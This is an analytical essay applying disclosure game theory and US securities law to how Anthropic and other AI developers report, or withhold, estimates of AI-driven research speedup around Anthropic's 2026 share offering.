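Anthropic's leaders may mean what they say about the danger. Amodei has defended the company's record by citing choices such as delaying Mythos, supporting export controls, refusing to sell to companies based in China and backing SB 53, a California transparency law for frontier developers. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that the company gave up a lot by making these choices, though he thinks other considerations compelled it in several cases. Critics point to its vast computing deals and to a revision of its safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

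On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic can confirm the original or new date, and that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The shares rose about 7% that day, but index funds had to buy them at the close, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought the delay would cost.

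Sincere concern explains the warnings and some of the costly choices much better than it explains the August wording. A company that wanted to alarm officials about accelerating research would have had good reason to publish "plausibly above 2x". It might have held back for fear of encouraging rivals to race, but then it probably would not have announced the 26% a month later. Within a large company, some people may sincerely want regulation while others prefer a reassuring sentence in a risk report.

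#### Rules that burden rivals more

Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can profit from a change that raises its own costs if it raises competitors' costs by more. If a testing and reporting law cost every frontier developer $50 million a year, it would take a quarter of the revenue of a developer with annual sales of $200 million. It would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, based on its revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

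Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Under this compulsory pause, a rival four months behind would remain about four months behind. The leader would keep its place but start earning from its next model later. If the rule applied only to models that advance the frontier, followers could catch up. Whether the proposal favours Anthropic therefore depends on which developers it covers and who leads when it takes effect.

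Anthropic's record on state law gives mixed evidence about its motives. Its policy framework opposes overriding state AI safety laws unless a federal law is at least as strong. Yet a draft bill it shared with Congress would have overridden significant parts of state law, and thezvi judged the bill not clearly better than no bill. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei's second essay on slowing down opposed broad pre-emption of state law and presented his proposals as a minimum.

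AI developers also face the charge of "doom marketing", which Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) describes as promoting products as so good that they're bad. An alarming figure may attract customers and investors even if it worries officials. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan.

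A company's request for disclosure rules is better evidence of sincerity when the rules would expose the figure that could hurt it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their computing power. Publishing how it divides its computing power exposes Anthropic to criticism over its 6% figure. But the list leaves out the research speedup, the one quantity for which Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold.

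## Predicting what is said when investors, rivals and regulators all read it

A developer that publishes a 3x research speedup pleases investors, worries officials and shows rivals what AI might do for their own research. A public report reaches everyone, so the developer has to weigh all three reactions. More precise information always helps a person who decides alone, but *Strategic Accounting Disclosure* (Stocken, 2012) points out that this rule does not hold when several people act on the same report.

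### Investors against regulators

Suppose again that speedups are spread evenly between 1x and 3x, that a developer can prove its figure, and that publishing lowers its payoff by 0.4 points because rivals use the information. The developer gains 1 point for each 1x in investors' estimate of its speedup and loses *w* points for each 1x in regulators' estimate. Both groups read the same report and form the same estimate, so each 1x in that estimate changes the developer's payoff by 1 − *w* points.

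If *w* is below 1, the developer wants a high estimate, and those below the threshold *t* stay silent:

(1 − *w*)*t* − 0.4 = (1 − *w*)(1 + *t*)/2, so *t* = 1 + 0.8/(1 − *w*)

If *w* is above 1, the developer wants a low estimate. Developers above the threshold *t* now stay silent, and readers estimate them at (*t* + 3)/2. The threshold is *t* = 3 − 0.8/(*w* − 1).

| *w* | Developers that publish | Developers that stay silent | Readers' estimate of a silent developer |
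|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Above 1.8x | Below 1.8x (40%) | 1.4x |
| 0.5 | Above 2.6x | Below 2.6x (80%) | 1.8x |
| 1 | None | All | 2x |
| 1.5 | Below 1.4x | Above 1.4x (80%) | 2.2x |
| 2 | Below 2.2x | Above 2.2x (40%) | 2.6x |

No developer publishes at any *w* from 0.6 to 1.4, because the two reactions nearly cancel and what is left is less than the 0.4. Equal numbers of developers are silent at *w* = 0 and *w* = 2, but their average speedup is 1.4x at *w* = 0 and 2.6x at *w* = 2. An analyst who thinks only about investors would therefore badly underestimate the speedup of a developer that is staying silent to avoid regulators' reaction.

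The meaning of silence can also change for a single developer. Suppose *w* is 1.5, and a coming share sale triples the value of investors' opinion to the developer. Each 1x increase in readers' estimate of the speedup used to leave the developer 0.5 points worse off overall, and now leaves it 1.5 points better off. The developer used to stay silent if its speedup was above 1.4x, but now it stays silent only if its speedup is below about 1.53x.

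Readers may not know which group a developer cares about more. If they think *w* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, they estimate any silent developer's speedup at 2x. A developer with *w* = 0 then publishes only if its speedup is above 2.4x, and one with *w* = 2 only if its speedup is below 1.6x. In both cases 70% are silent, compared with 40% when readers know *w*. Developers can therefore stay silent more easily when readers are unsure of their motives, much as they can when readers are unsure whether they have measured their speedup.

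Published figures can help settle the doubt. Anthropic published estimates of at least 1.5x and then 1.7x in its system cards, but left an estimate just below 2x out of its public August risk report. A developer that cared only about investors would have published the highest estimate and withheld the lower ones. In the example, a *w* of 1.7 gives a threshold of about 1.86x, which would produce the pattern seen here. But three figures from different documents are weak evidence, and the weights may differ between documents.

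Lawsuits can have a similar effect to regulators. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models firms that shareholders may sue for withholding bad news. In the model, this risk makes firms publish good news less often, because readers no longer assume that a quiet firm is hiding something bad.

Regulators may also dislike it when firms disclose nothing. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, found that firms threatened with stricter disclosure rules publish more, but mostly just enough to prevent the rules. Often, preventing them requires some firms to disclose more than others, so each firm would prefer its competitors to be the ones disclosing more.

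### Investors against rivals

The 0.4 cost assumes that rivals do the same damage whatever the figure is. In *Financial disclosure policy in an entry game*, Darrough and Stoughton (1990) instead model a potential competitor that decides whether to enter the market after seeing what the established firm publishes. Good news raises the firm's share price but may attract the competitor. They find that the threat of entry can encourage disclosure.

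Suppose a large speedup would convince a chipmaker that it could build frontier models quickly too. A developer has either good news, worth $10 billion to its investors, or bad news, worth $4 billion, and readers think the two equally likely. Entry by the chipmaker would cost the developer $4 billion.

- If the chipmaker will enter unless it sees bad news, silence is worth $7 billion − $4 billion = $3 billion. A developer with good news can get $6 billion by publishing, so it publishes. Silence now reveals bad news.
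- If the chipmaker will stay out unless it sees good news, silence is worth $7 billion. Publishing good news would still bring only $6 billion, so both kinds of developer can stay silent.

A developer therefore has less to lose by publishing good news when a competitor is likely to enter anyway. This could help explain Li's finding that firms disclose more when they face potential entrants.

*Voluntary financial disclosure in an entry game with continua of types* (Feltham and Xie, 1992) extended the model to a continuous range of news and to competitors that know their own entry costs better than the firm does. In this version, firms may publish some good and some bad news and withhold the rest, because they want investors to see good news and competitors to see bad news.

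Whether a firm wants rivals to believe its costs are high or low depends on whether they face the same costs. Ackert, Church and Sankar (1998), in *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition*, tested this with 96 students, half playing managers and half playing competitors. Managers sometimes learned the cost of making a product and could then reveal it truthfully or say nothing. When both firms had the same cost, managers revealed high costs more often than low ones, and competitors who learned of the highest cost cut their production. When the cost applied only to the manager's firm, theory predicted that managers would reveal low costs to discourage the competitor, but whether the cost was high or low made no clear difference.

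How rivals react to an AI developer's reported speedup depends on where the speedup comes from. If it comes from coding agents that anyone can buy, a high figure encourages rivals to buy more of them, so the developer has reason to understate the speedup. If it comes from methods that rivals can't copy, a high figure may discourage them instead.

The students' behaviour also departed from the unraveling result. When everyone knew the manager had the information, managers withheld it more often than they revealed it. Ackert and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by King and Wallin with investors and a competitor whose behaviour the experimenters had fixed in advance. Its results also fitted partial disclosure better than full disclosure.

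### When a second reader makes a claim believable

So far we have assumed that the developer can prove its figure. If it can't, and every developer wants the same response from its readers, those readers should ignore what it says. A second reader can change this by giving slow developers less reason to make the same claims as fast ones.

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, compare what a speaker can credibly tell each of two audiences in private with what it can credibly tell both in public. Suppose a developer is either fast or slow, and it loses 2 points if regulators think it is fast. If investors think it is fast, a developer that really is fast gains 3 points, but a slow one gains only 1 because it will soon disappoint them.

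In private, either kind of developer would tell investors that it is fast and regulators that it is slow, so neither group learns anything. In public, it has to tell both groups the same thing. A fast developer gains 3 − 2 = 1 point by saying "fast", while a slow one would lose 1 point, so both kinds of developer tell the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this effect "mutual discipline".

Changing the numbers gives other outcomes:

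| Value of seeming fast to investors, for a fast and a slow developer | Cost of seeming fast to regulators | Credible to investors in private | Credible to regulators in private | Credible in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 and −1 | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 and −1 | 4 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | No | No | No |

The third row shows what Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A developer could be honest with investors in private, but its public claims are uninformative because it fears regulators.

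They also show that a speaker may prefer to reveal nothing even when it could be honest in public. Suppose everyone thinks a silent developer has a 50% chance of being fast. Investors buy its shares if they think the chance is above 30%, but regulators act only if it is above 70%. A silent developer then gets the investors' money without the regulators' attention. With the numbers in the first row, a fast developer gets 3 points by staying silent instead of 1 by telling the truth, and a slow one gets 1 instead of 0. Vague talk of rapid progress could help an AI developer in the same way, as long as regulators need stronger evidence than investors do.

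In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a speaker who could be honest with each audience in private could also be honest with both in public. This result depends on there being only two kinds of speaker. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) added a third kind and found cases where private talk is credible but public talk isn't. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov) reported a laboratory test that found clear evidence that adding a second listener changes communication between the speaker and the first.

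#### A rival as the second reader

Gigler (1994), in *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures*, applies this idea to a firm that is raising money while facing a rival. The firm knows how strong demand will be. It wants investors to expect strong demand and pay more for its shares, and it wants the rival to expect weak demand and produce less. Neither would believe what the firm told them in private. But if the firm exaggerates demand to investors in public, it also encourages the rival to produce more, so a broad public claim such as "strong" or "weak" is credible.

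This example applies the formulas in Raghunandan (2015), *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Disclosures (Gigler ’94)*, to a firm that needs $13.9 billion and faces demand exactly halfway between the weakest and the strongest possible.

| Public claim | Firm's profit | Share of the firm it must sell | Profit left for existing owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weak" | $56 billion | 51% | $27 billion |
| "Strong" | $34 billion | 19% | $27 billion |

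(Price equals demand minus the two firms' total output, demand is spread evenly between 1 and 3, and each unit of profit is $100 billion.)

Saying "weak" holds the rival back, but the firm then has to sell more than half of itself to raise the money. At this level of demand the two effects balance. The owners do better if the firm says "strong" when demand is higher and "weak" when it is lower, so both claims are truthful.

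This works only while the firm needs between about $9 billion and $23 billion. If it needs less, it cares mostly about the rival and says "weak" whatever the truth. If it needs more, it always says "strong". A very large share sale can therefore make optimistic claims that no one can check less credible, even if rivals are listening. This is relevant to Anthropic, whose share sale KSL described beforehand as possibly the largest ever.

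### What Anthropic told different readers

Anthropic has described its acceleration in very different terms in documents meant for officials, technical readers and customers. Its chief executive used the strongest wording in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He was arguing that developers should slow down and that governments should help coordinate the slowdown.

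| Statement in 2026 | Likely readers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day is 8x the 2024 level (June report) | Customers, investors and the public | Coding output |
| Acceleration of less than 2x (August risk report) | Safety researchers and officials | Anthropic's overall pace of progress |
| "Drastically faster" (September essay) | Officials and the public | Progress in AI generally |
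| At least 1.5x, then 1.7x (system cards) | Technical readers | How fast Anthropic's models are improving, compared with its past rate |

The statements differ mostly because they measure different things. A company deciding whether to buy coding agents has good reason to look at code per engineer. An investor who took the 8x figure for a research speedup would be far too optimistic. In an earlier policy essay, Anthropic also gave officials an activity measure, saying that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies.

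"Drastically faster" is also consistent with the system cards. At 1.7x, a developer makes in about seven months the progress that used to take a year, which many people would call drastic. But the phrase would fit 3x equally well, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the speedup much.

The essay and METR's November assessment seem to disagree about timing. METR compared progress since October 2025 with earlier progress, while Amodei dated the change to the summer of 2026. Both could be right if AI became the main cause only in the summer, since METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

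The essay also states the cause more confidently than METR, which called AI only the likely main cause. According to thezvi, Anthropic staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, not from AI working alone. An official who reads about AI building the next generation of AI could easily picture something more autonomous, although Amodei wrote only that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen".

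"Less than 2x" in the August report does conflict with "drastically faster" in the September essay, published four weeks later. Given Anthropic's private estimate in August, the essay, though it contained no figure, probably gave a more accurate impression of what the company believed than the public risk report did.

The stronger wording appeared in the essay that asked officials to act, which is odd if officials simply punish developers that look fast. One explanation is that the essay was about the whole industry, so any rules that followed would bind Anthropic's rivals too, whereas the August figure concerned a threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy. In the model, *w* would then be lower for claims about AI in general than for claims about one developer. Amodei may also simply have wanted to warn people.

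Investors read the essay too. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described a commercial tension in the essay's timing, because Anthropic had already submitted a confidential draft prospectus. An investor can interpret a warning that AI is speeding up AI research as a forecast of better products.

Readers' reactions diverged even more after the sequel of 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledged that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compared Anthropic's promised 14-day wait to a driver slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Investors seemed untroubled, since the shares rose that day. The shares had fallen below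 their $83 offer price the week before (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Critics can be disappointed that a pledge requires little change, and investors can be reassured for the same reason.

### Telling one reader in private

Private disclosure lets a developer avoid some of these conflicts. If it shows its speedup only to a regulator, rivals learn nothing and the 0.4 cost disappears. Unraveling can then restart from the lowest figures, provided the developer can prove its figure and the regulator knows it has one. Without proof, private claims may be worth even less than public ones, because the developer can tailor its claim to each reader.

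An embedded evaluator can supply the proof. Amodei compares such evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. An evaluator that neither owns shares nor sells models has much less use for the figure than an investor or rival does. It can also tell officials whether the developer's public wording is fair.

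However, it is difficult to share information with only one reader, because people act on what they learn. If a few investors see a high speedup and buy shares, the price may rise and alert everyone else. If an official sees the figure and imposes new duties on the developer, outsiders can guess that the speedup was high. Some readers also belong to more than one group. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and competes with it.

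Even a modest risk of a leak can deter a developer from telling investors its figure. Suppose *w* is 1, so nobody publishes and all readers estimate 2x. A developer at 2.8x that shows its figure only to investors gains 0.8 points. If the figure leaks, the regulators' reaction cancels that gain, and the rivals' use of the figure leaves the developer 0.4 points worse off than if it had told nobody. Telling investors is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of a leak is below two-thirds. For a developer at 2.2x, which has less to gain, the chance must be below one-third.

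A developer's request for secrecy can itself reveal something about its speedup. Farrell and Gibbons left open what a listener should infer when a speaker tells them privately something the speaker could have said in public. If developers ask for a confidential meeting only when their speedup is high, anyone who hears about the meeting can guess that the speedup is high. Holding the meetings on a fixed schedule would avoid this.

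## Applying securities law to speedup information

A developer that sells shares to the American public must disclose some of what it knows. The main disclosure rules don't mention research speedups, so a lawyer would ask whether the speedup is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important, and then whether a general rule requires the developer to disclose it. Even without such a rule, the developer may have to disclose the speedup if leaving it out would make another of its statements misleading.

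Suppose a developer worth about $1 trillion is about to sell shares for the first time. It has an internal estimate that AI speeds up its research 1.9x, but it has told the public only that AI makes its research "significantly faster".

### Whether the figure is material

The Supreme Court set the test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about what shareholders needed to know before voting on a takeover. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, because it significantly changes the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a looser test, under which a fact was material if a shareholder merely might find it important, fearing that companies would bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". Grossman raised a similar concern five years later.

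The importance of a developer's speedup figure therefore depends on what investors already know. A figure of 1.9x adds little if an outside evaluator has published its own estimate of 1.9x, but it adds a lot if the best public estimate is 1.2x.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) extended the test to events that might not happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had denied three times that it was discussing a merger, although talks were under way. The Court told judges to weigh both the probability of such an event and its size. Suppose the developer sees a 40% chance that its speedup will bring its next model out six months early, which would add $100 billion to its value. The expected gain is $40 billion, or 4% of the company's value, and most investors would want to know. With a 2% chance, the expected gain would be 0.2%.

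An estimate with a wide margin of error can still be material. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company had not disclosed reports that its cold remedy destroyed some users' sense of smell. The company argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant, but the Court held that investors might reasonably care about them anyway.

For a company that mainly sells frontier models, a 1.9x research speedup is probably material. Anthropic would find it hard to argue otherwise because, on thezvi's reading, it claims in its prospectus that its business will lose to rivals if AI does not start improving AI.

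### Whether a rule requires it

A company may keep a material fact to itself unless it has a duty to disclose it. As the Court put it in *Basic*, "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". The SEC creates most of these duties in a set of rules called Regulation S-K. Three of them could cover a speedup:

- In management's discussion of its results, a company must describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income, whether good or bad.
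- In the description of its business, it must cover material facts such as the status of new products and competitive conditions.
- Under risk factors, it must explain what makes the investment risky.

If agents have cut the time between the developer's models from eight months to five and added $2 billion a year to its computing costs, the developer probably has to discuss both effects. The rules require a company to describe the trend and its likely consequences, which it can usually do without publishing the internal estimate behind them (here, "1.9x").

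If the developer does put a performance metric in management's discussion, the SEC, in guidance from 2020, asks it to define the metric, explain how the metric is calculated and say why it is useful to investors. The same information would help readers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's activity measures.

The disclosure duty covers only trends that managers know about, which gives a developer another reason not to estimate its speedup. Avoiding an estimate doesn't always remove the duty, though, because managers who can see models arriving sooner know about the trend even without one.

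### Silence and half-truths

In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court decided what investors can do when a company breaks the rule on known trends. A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil, and a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened demand for that oil. Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its reports. When it later announced a drop in storage contracts, its shares fell about 41%, and Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud.

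The Court ruled unanimously for Macquarie. It held that a pure omission, in which a company says nothing on a subject, does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that bans misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to speak. A half-truth does violate it, because the missing fact makes something the company said misleading. The Court compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The SEC can still punish pure omissions, but investors can't use this part of the rule to recover losses caused by them.

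The developer in the example has already said its research is "significantly faster". A court would probably treat that phrase alone as puffery. If the developer said "less than 2x" instead, the statement would be literally true, so the dispute would be over how investors understood it. An investor who understood it as 1.3x could argue that the developer had left out the most important fact.

*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) would help that investor. Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had told buyers of its shares that it believed its contracts were legal. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from it. A developer that writes "we believe our speedup is below 2x" could mislead investors in this way if it omits that its analysts consider more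 than 2x plausible.

Risk factors can mislead investors in a similar way. Google discovered in 2018 that a flaw in its Google+ social network had exposed users' private data, and an internal memo warned that disclosing the flaw would attract regulators. Its parent, Alphabet, then said in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the federal appeals court that covers California let a shareholder suit go ahead, because a warning that something could happen may mislead readers when it already has. The memo is a rare written record of a company considering political costs before deciding not to disclose.

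### Why a prospectus is riskier than a blog post

A company offering shares to the public must file with the SEC a registration statement, which consists mainly of the prospectus that investors read. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for material misstatements in the registration statement, even innocent ones. Buyers can also sue if the company left out material facts that the rules required. As the Court pointed out, the kind of pure omission that Moab could not sue over would therefore be grounds for a suit if it occurred in a registration statement.

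Directors and underwriters can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence. Directors and underwriters therefore have a personal reason to ask about a speedup before the sale.

| What the developer does with its 1.9x estimate | In the prospectus for its first share sale | In a later annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing about AI speeding up research | Liable if the rules required the fact | The SEC can act, but buyers can't sue under Rule 10b-5 for silence alone |
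| Says "less than 2x" | Liable if the statement misled investors, even by mistake | Liable if it misled them knowingly or recklessly |
| Claims 3x | Liable | Liable if it knew the claim was false or was reckless |
| Forecasts 3x for next year | No statutory protection for forecasts | Largely protected from private suits if it gives meaningful warnings |

(The table assumes that the speedup is material and that buyers lost money.)

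The last assumption matters because Section 11 compensates buyers who paid too much. Suppose the developer sells 980 million shares at $83 and leaves out its 1.9x estimate. If the estimate was good news that would have made the shares worth $90, the buyers underpaid and have no damages. If research was moving so fast that the developer later had to halt training, and this drove the shares down to $70, the buyers could claim up to $13 a share, or about $12.7 billion.

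Securities law deters a developer from exaggerating its speedup much more than from understating it. A developer that understates its speedup to avoid regulators' attention faces little risk of shareholder lawsuits unless the speed itself harms the company, for example through delays, accidents or new duties.

Some buyers can't use Section 11 because the Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that they must show their shares came from the registered offering. This is difficult once other shares are trading alongside them. At Anthropic, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). People who bought directly in the offering can still trace their shares, but those who bought on the exchange may struggle to do so.

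### Forecasts, private briefings and publicity

Congress created a safe harbor for forward-looking statements in 1995, but it does not cover initial public offerings. Alphabet has considerable protection if it tells investors that it expects AI to double its pace of research next year and is wrong. A developer making the same forecast in its first prospectus can rely only on a narrower court-made doctrine, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. A developer going public is therefore better off describing past results than making forecasts. Neither the safe harbor nor the court doctrine protects an estimate of today's speedup, because that is a claim about the present.

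Regulation FD, which the SEC adopted in 2000, stops a listed company from giving material information to some investors first. If an executive tells a fund manager that the speedup is 1.9x, the company must publish the figure at the same time, or promptly afterwards if the disclosure was accidental. The rule covers disclosures to market professionals and to shareholders who are likely to trade, but not to people who agree to keep the information confidential, so a developer can still show its estimate to an evaluator such as METR or to a government agency.

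Regulation FD does not apply to a company before it lists. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC alongside its public offering. Buyers of that size can ask for information that the public doesn't get, although fraud law applies to what the seller tells them. Alphabet is a rival as well as an investor, so Anthropic had good reason to tell it less than it might have told a pension fund.

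Securities law also bars employees who know of a material speedup from trading their company's shares until the speedup is public. If many employees can estimate the speedup from internal dashboards, never publishing the figure makes it harder for them to sell shares legally.

Publicity rules give a developer an innocent reason to be quiet around an offering. Before it files publicly, a company may not offer its shares to the general public, and the SEC treats publicity that stirs up interest in the shares as an offer. The company may publish a bare notice, as Anthropic (2026) did on 1 June when it announced a confidential draft filing without giving a price, a number of shares or any information about its business. After the public filing, written offers generally have to take the form of a prospectus. This rule can be strict. In 2004, *Playboy* printed an interview with Google's founders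 shortly before the company's shares went on sale, and Google added the interview to its prospectus.

A company may continue to publish ordinary factual information for customers, so a regular report on how much code its AI writes is fairly safe, but a new speedup estimate with forecasts, released while bankers are selling the shares, is not. Another rule protects statements that a company makes more than 30 days before filing if they don't mention the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to stop them from spreading further during those 30 days. Amodei's September essay, which used the phrase "drastically faster", came out 44 days before the filing. Sam McCandlish commented on METR's report ten days after the filing. According to ETV Bharat, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but, as a lawyer would have wanted, he gave no figure for the speedup.

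A company may redact terms from exhibits, such as contracts with chip suppliers, if the terms are not material and it treats them as confidential. The rule would let a developer redact the price it pays for computing power, but not omit a material fact that the prospectus must contain just because rivals could use it. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report rest on an agreement between the two organisations, not on this rule.

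### What Anthropic filed

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October. According to its cover, the information is incomplete and may change, and no regulator has judged its accuracy. SEC staff question a company about its draft but do not check the claims as an evaluator would.

The filing has 335 pages, 93 of them on risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In it, Anthropic warned that using its models to build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Anthropic came closest to disclosing a speedup when it wrote that using AI to accelerate its research "may cause the capabilities of our models to advance more rapidly" than its safety work, a sentence quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*.

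Alphabet got into trouble for hypothetical wording such as "may". In its August risk report, Anthropic had already described research as significantly faster with AI, so the acceleration was not hypothetical, although the danger of capabilities outrunning safety work could still be. In its first amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic corrected a similar hypothetical by admitting that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it happened. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) reports that Anthropic linked its expectation of soon meeting its own threshold to internal measurements and its next models, and said it was still assessing the underlying data.

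UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic did not expect to be able to let Claude safely design new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it was considering changing its safety policy to keep people in control. An investor could take the need for oversight as a limit on the speedup, since human review is already a bottleneck.

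METR published its two reports three days later. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold, as thezvi reports. A prospectus that still described the threshold as a future possibility would then have been awkward to defend. Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November, in the same filing that set the price range at $70 to $78 a share, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so investors learned that the threshold had been met as they were deciding whether to buy.

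Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, and the stock opened on Nasdaq the next day at $111.50. The company and its selling shareholders raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

#### Whether the law changed the wording

Liability is a plausible reason for the rapid changes. In 15 days, Anthropic went from describing a possible risk to reporting a past event to saying that a threshold had been met, a sequence that fits what courts require of risk factors. But new data and METR's findings arrived in the same two weeks, and either could have caused the last change.

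Outsiders may soon be able to tell whether the SEC asked Anthropic about research acceleration. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* counts five confidential amendments before the public filing and compares successive drafts to find changes that look like responses to SEC questions, though it notes that some reflect business developments or the company's own choices. The SEC normally publishes its letters and the company's replies no earlier than 20 business days after it finishes a review, which would be mid-December at the earliest. Analysts should search them for questions about research acceleration.

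An omission is easier to notice when the form has a place for the missing information. Anthropic's October filing left the table of contractual obligations and the spaces for third-quarter revenue blank. Reporters noticed at once, and a week later Anthropic filled in most of the blanks, including $895.4 billion of obligations. The form has no line for a research speedup, so a prospectus that doesn't disclose one looks complete.

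#### Whether investors were owed more

Investors could find METR's public figure of 1.9x for Anthropic's acceleration, which weakens any claim that Anthropic misled them by leaving a figure out of the prospectus.

The forecasts for future models that Anthropic removed from METR's report are a harder case. If they implied a material change in revenue or costs, the rule on known trends required Anthropic to describe the change, even if that would help rivals. A general description would probably have been enough. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which requires it to balance shareholders' interests against the safe development of AI, but this status does not exempt it from the rule. Its safety reasons for withholding the forecasts from METR's readers do not exempt it either.

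Amodei's message on the day of the listing will be easier to check against later events. He promised to pace the training and deployment of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. A shareholder would have trouble suing over a promise as open-ended as Amodei's, but a company's records could show that it broke a specific commitment, such as waiting 14 days before using a new model for research.

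### SpaceX and Alphabet

Two of Anthropic's rivals belong to larger companies. A speedup is less likely to be material to a larger company, so the parent can lawfully say less about the same research. Suppose revealing a 1.9x research speedup would add $50 billion to the value of an AI business. That is 5% of the value of a $1 trillion developer but only 1.25% of the value of a $4 trillion conglomerate. Accountants often use 5% as a first screen for materiality, though the SEC's staff have warned since 1999 that smaller amounts can be material.

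SpaceX owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, but it also launches rockets and sells satellite internet access. According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, risks take up about 38 of the 277 pages in SpaceX's prospectus (14%) and about 80 of the 261 pages in the main body of a draft of Anthropic's (31%). Page counts are poor evidence of candour, because a company can hide an important risk among minor ones. But the gap is what one would expect if AI research matters less to SpaceX's investors than to Anthropic's.

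Alphabet was listed long before AI wrote much of its code, and it has given investors an activity measure. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on an earnings call in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, and that figure has since reached 50%. Because Alphabet disclosed the figure, it must not let it mislead investors, but a statement about code does not obviously imply anything about the pace of research. After *Macquarie*, Alphabet faces little risk of a shareholder suit for staying silent about the speedup itself unless it sells new shares.

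An investor can ask for more detail on an earnings call. If Alphabet's executives declined to say whether the company had estimated a speedup, investors would learn little, because companies routinely decline such questions. A plain "no" could be checked against company records and, if false, could be fraud.

### SEC policy on AI

The SEC can write a disclosure rule for a single subject, as it did for cyberattacks. Since 2023, it has required listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. The general disclosure rules set no such deadline for a jump in research speed, so a listed developer that discovers one just after filing a quarterly report can often wait until the next report to disclose it. Nasdaq's rules call for prompt disclosure of material news, but they allow a company to delay if it can keep the news confidential and has a legitimate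 business reason.

In December 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance under which companies would define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it and, where material, report its effects on internal operations separately from its effects on customers. Research speedups would fall under internal operations. The committee can only advise, and the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, has favoured general principles over separate requirements for each new technology. Under those principles, the SEC can punish a false claim about AI, as it did in the AI-washing cases, but it has no standard measure of research speedup to hold companies to.

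### Developers that stay private

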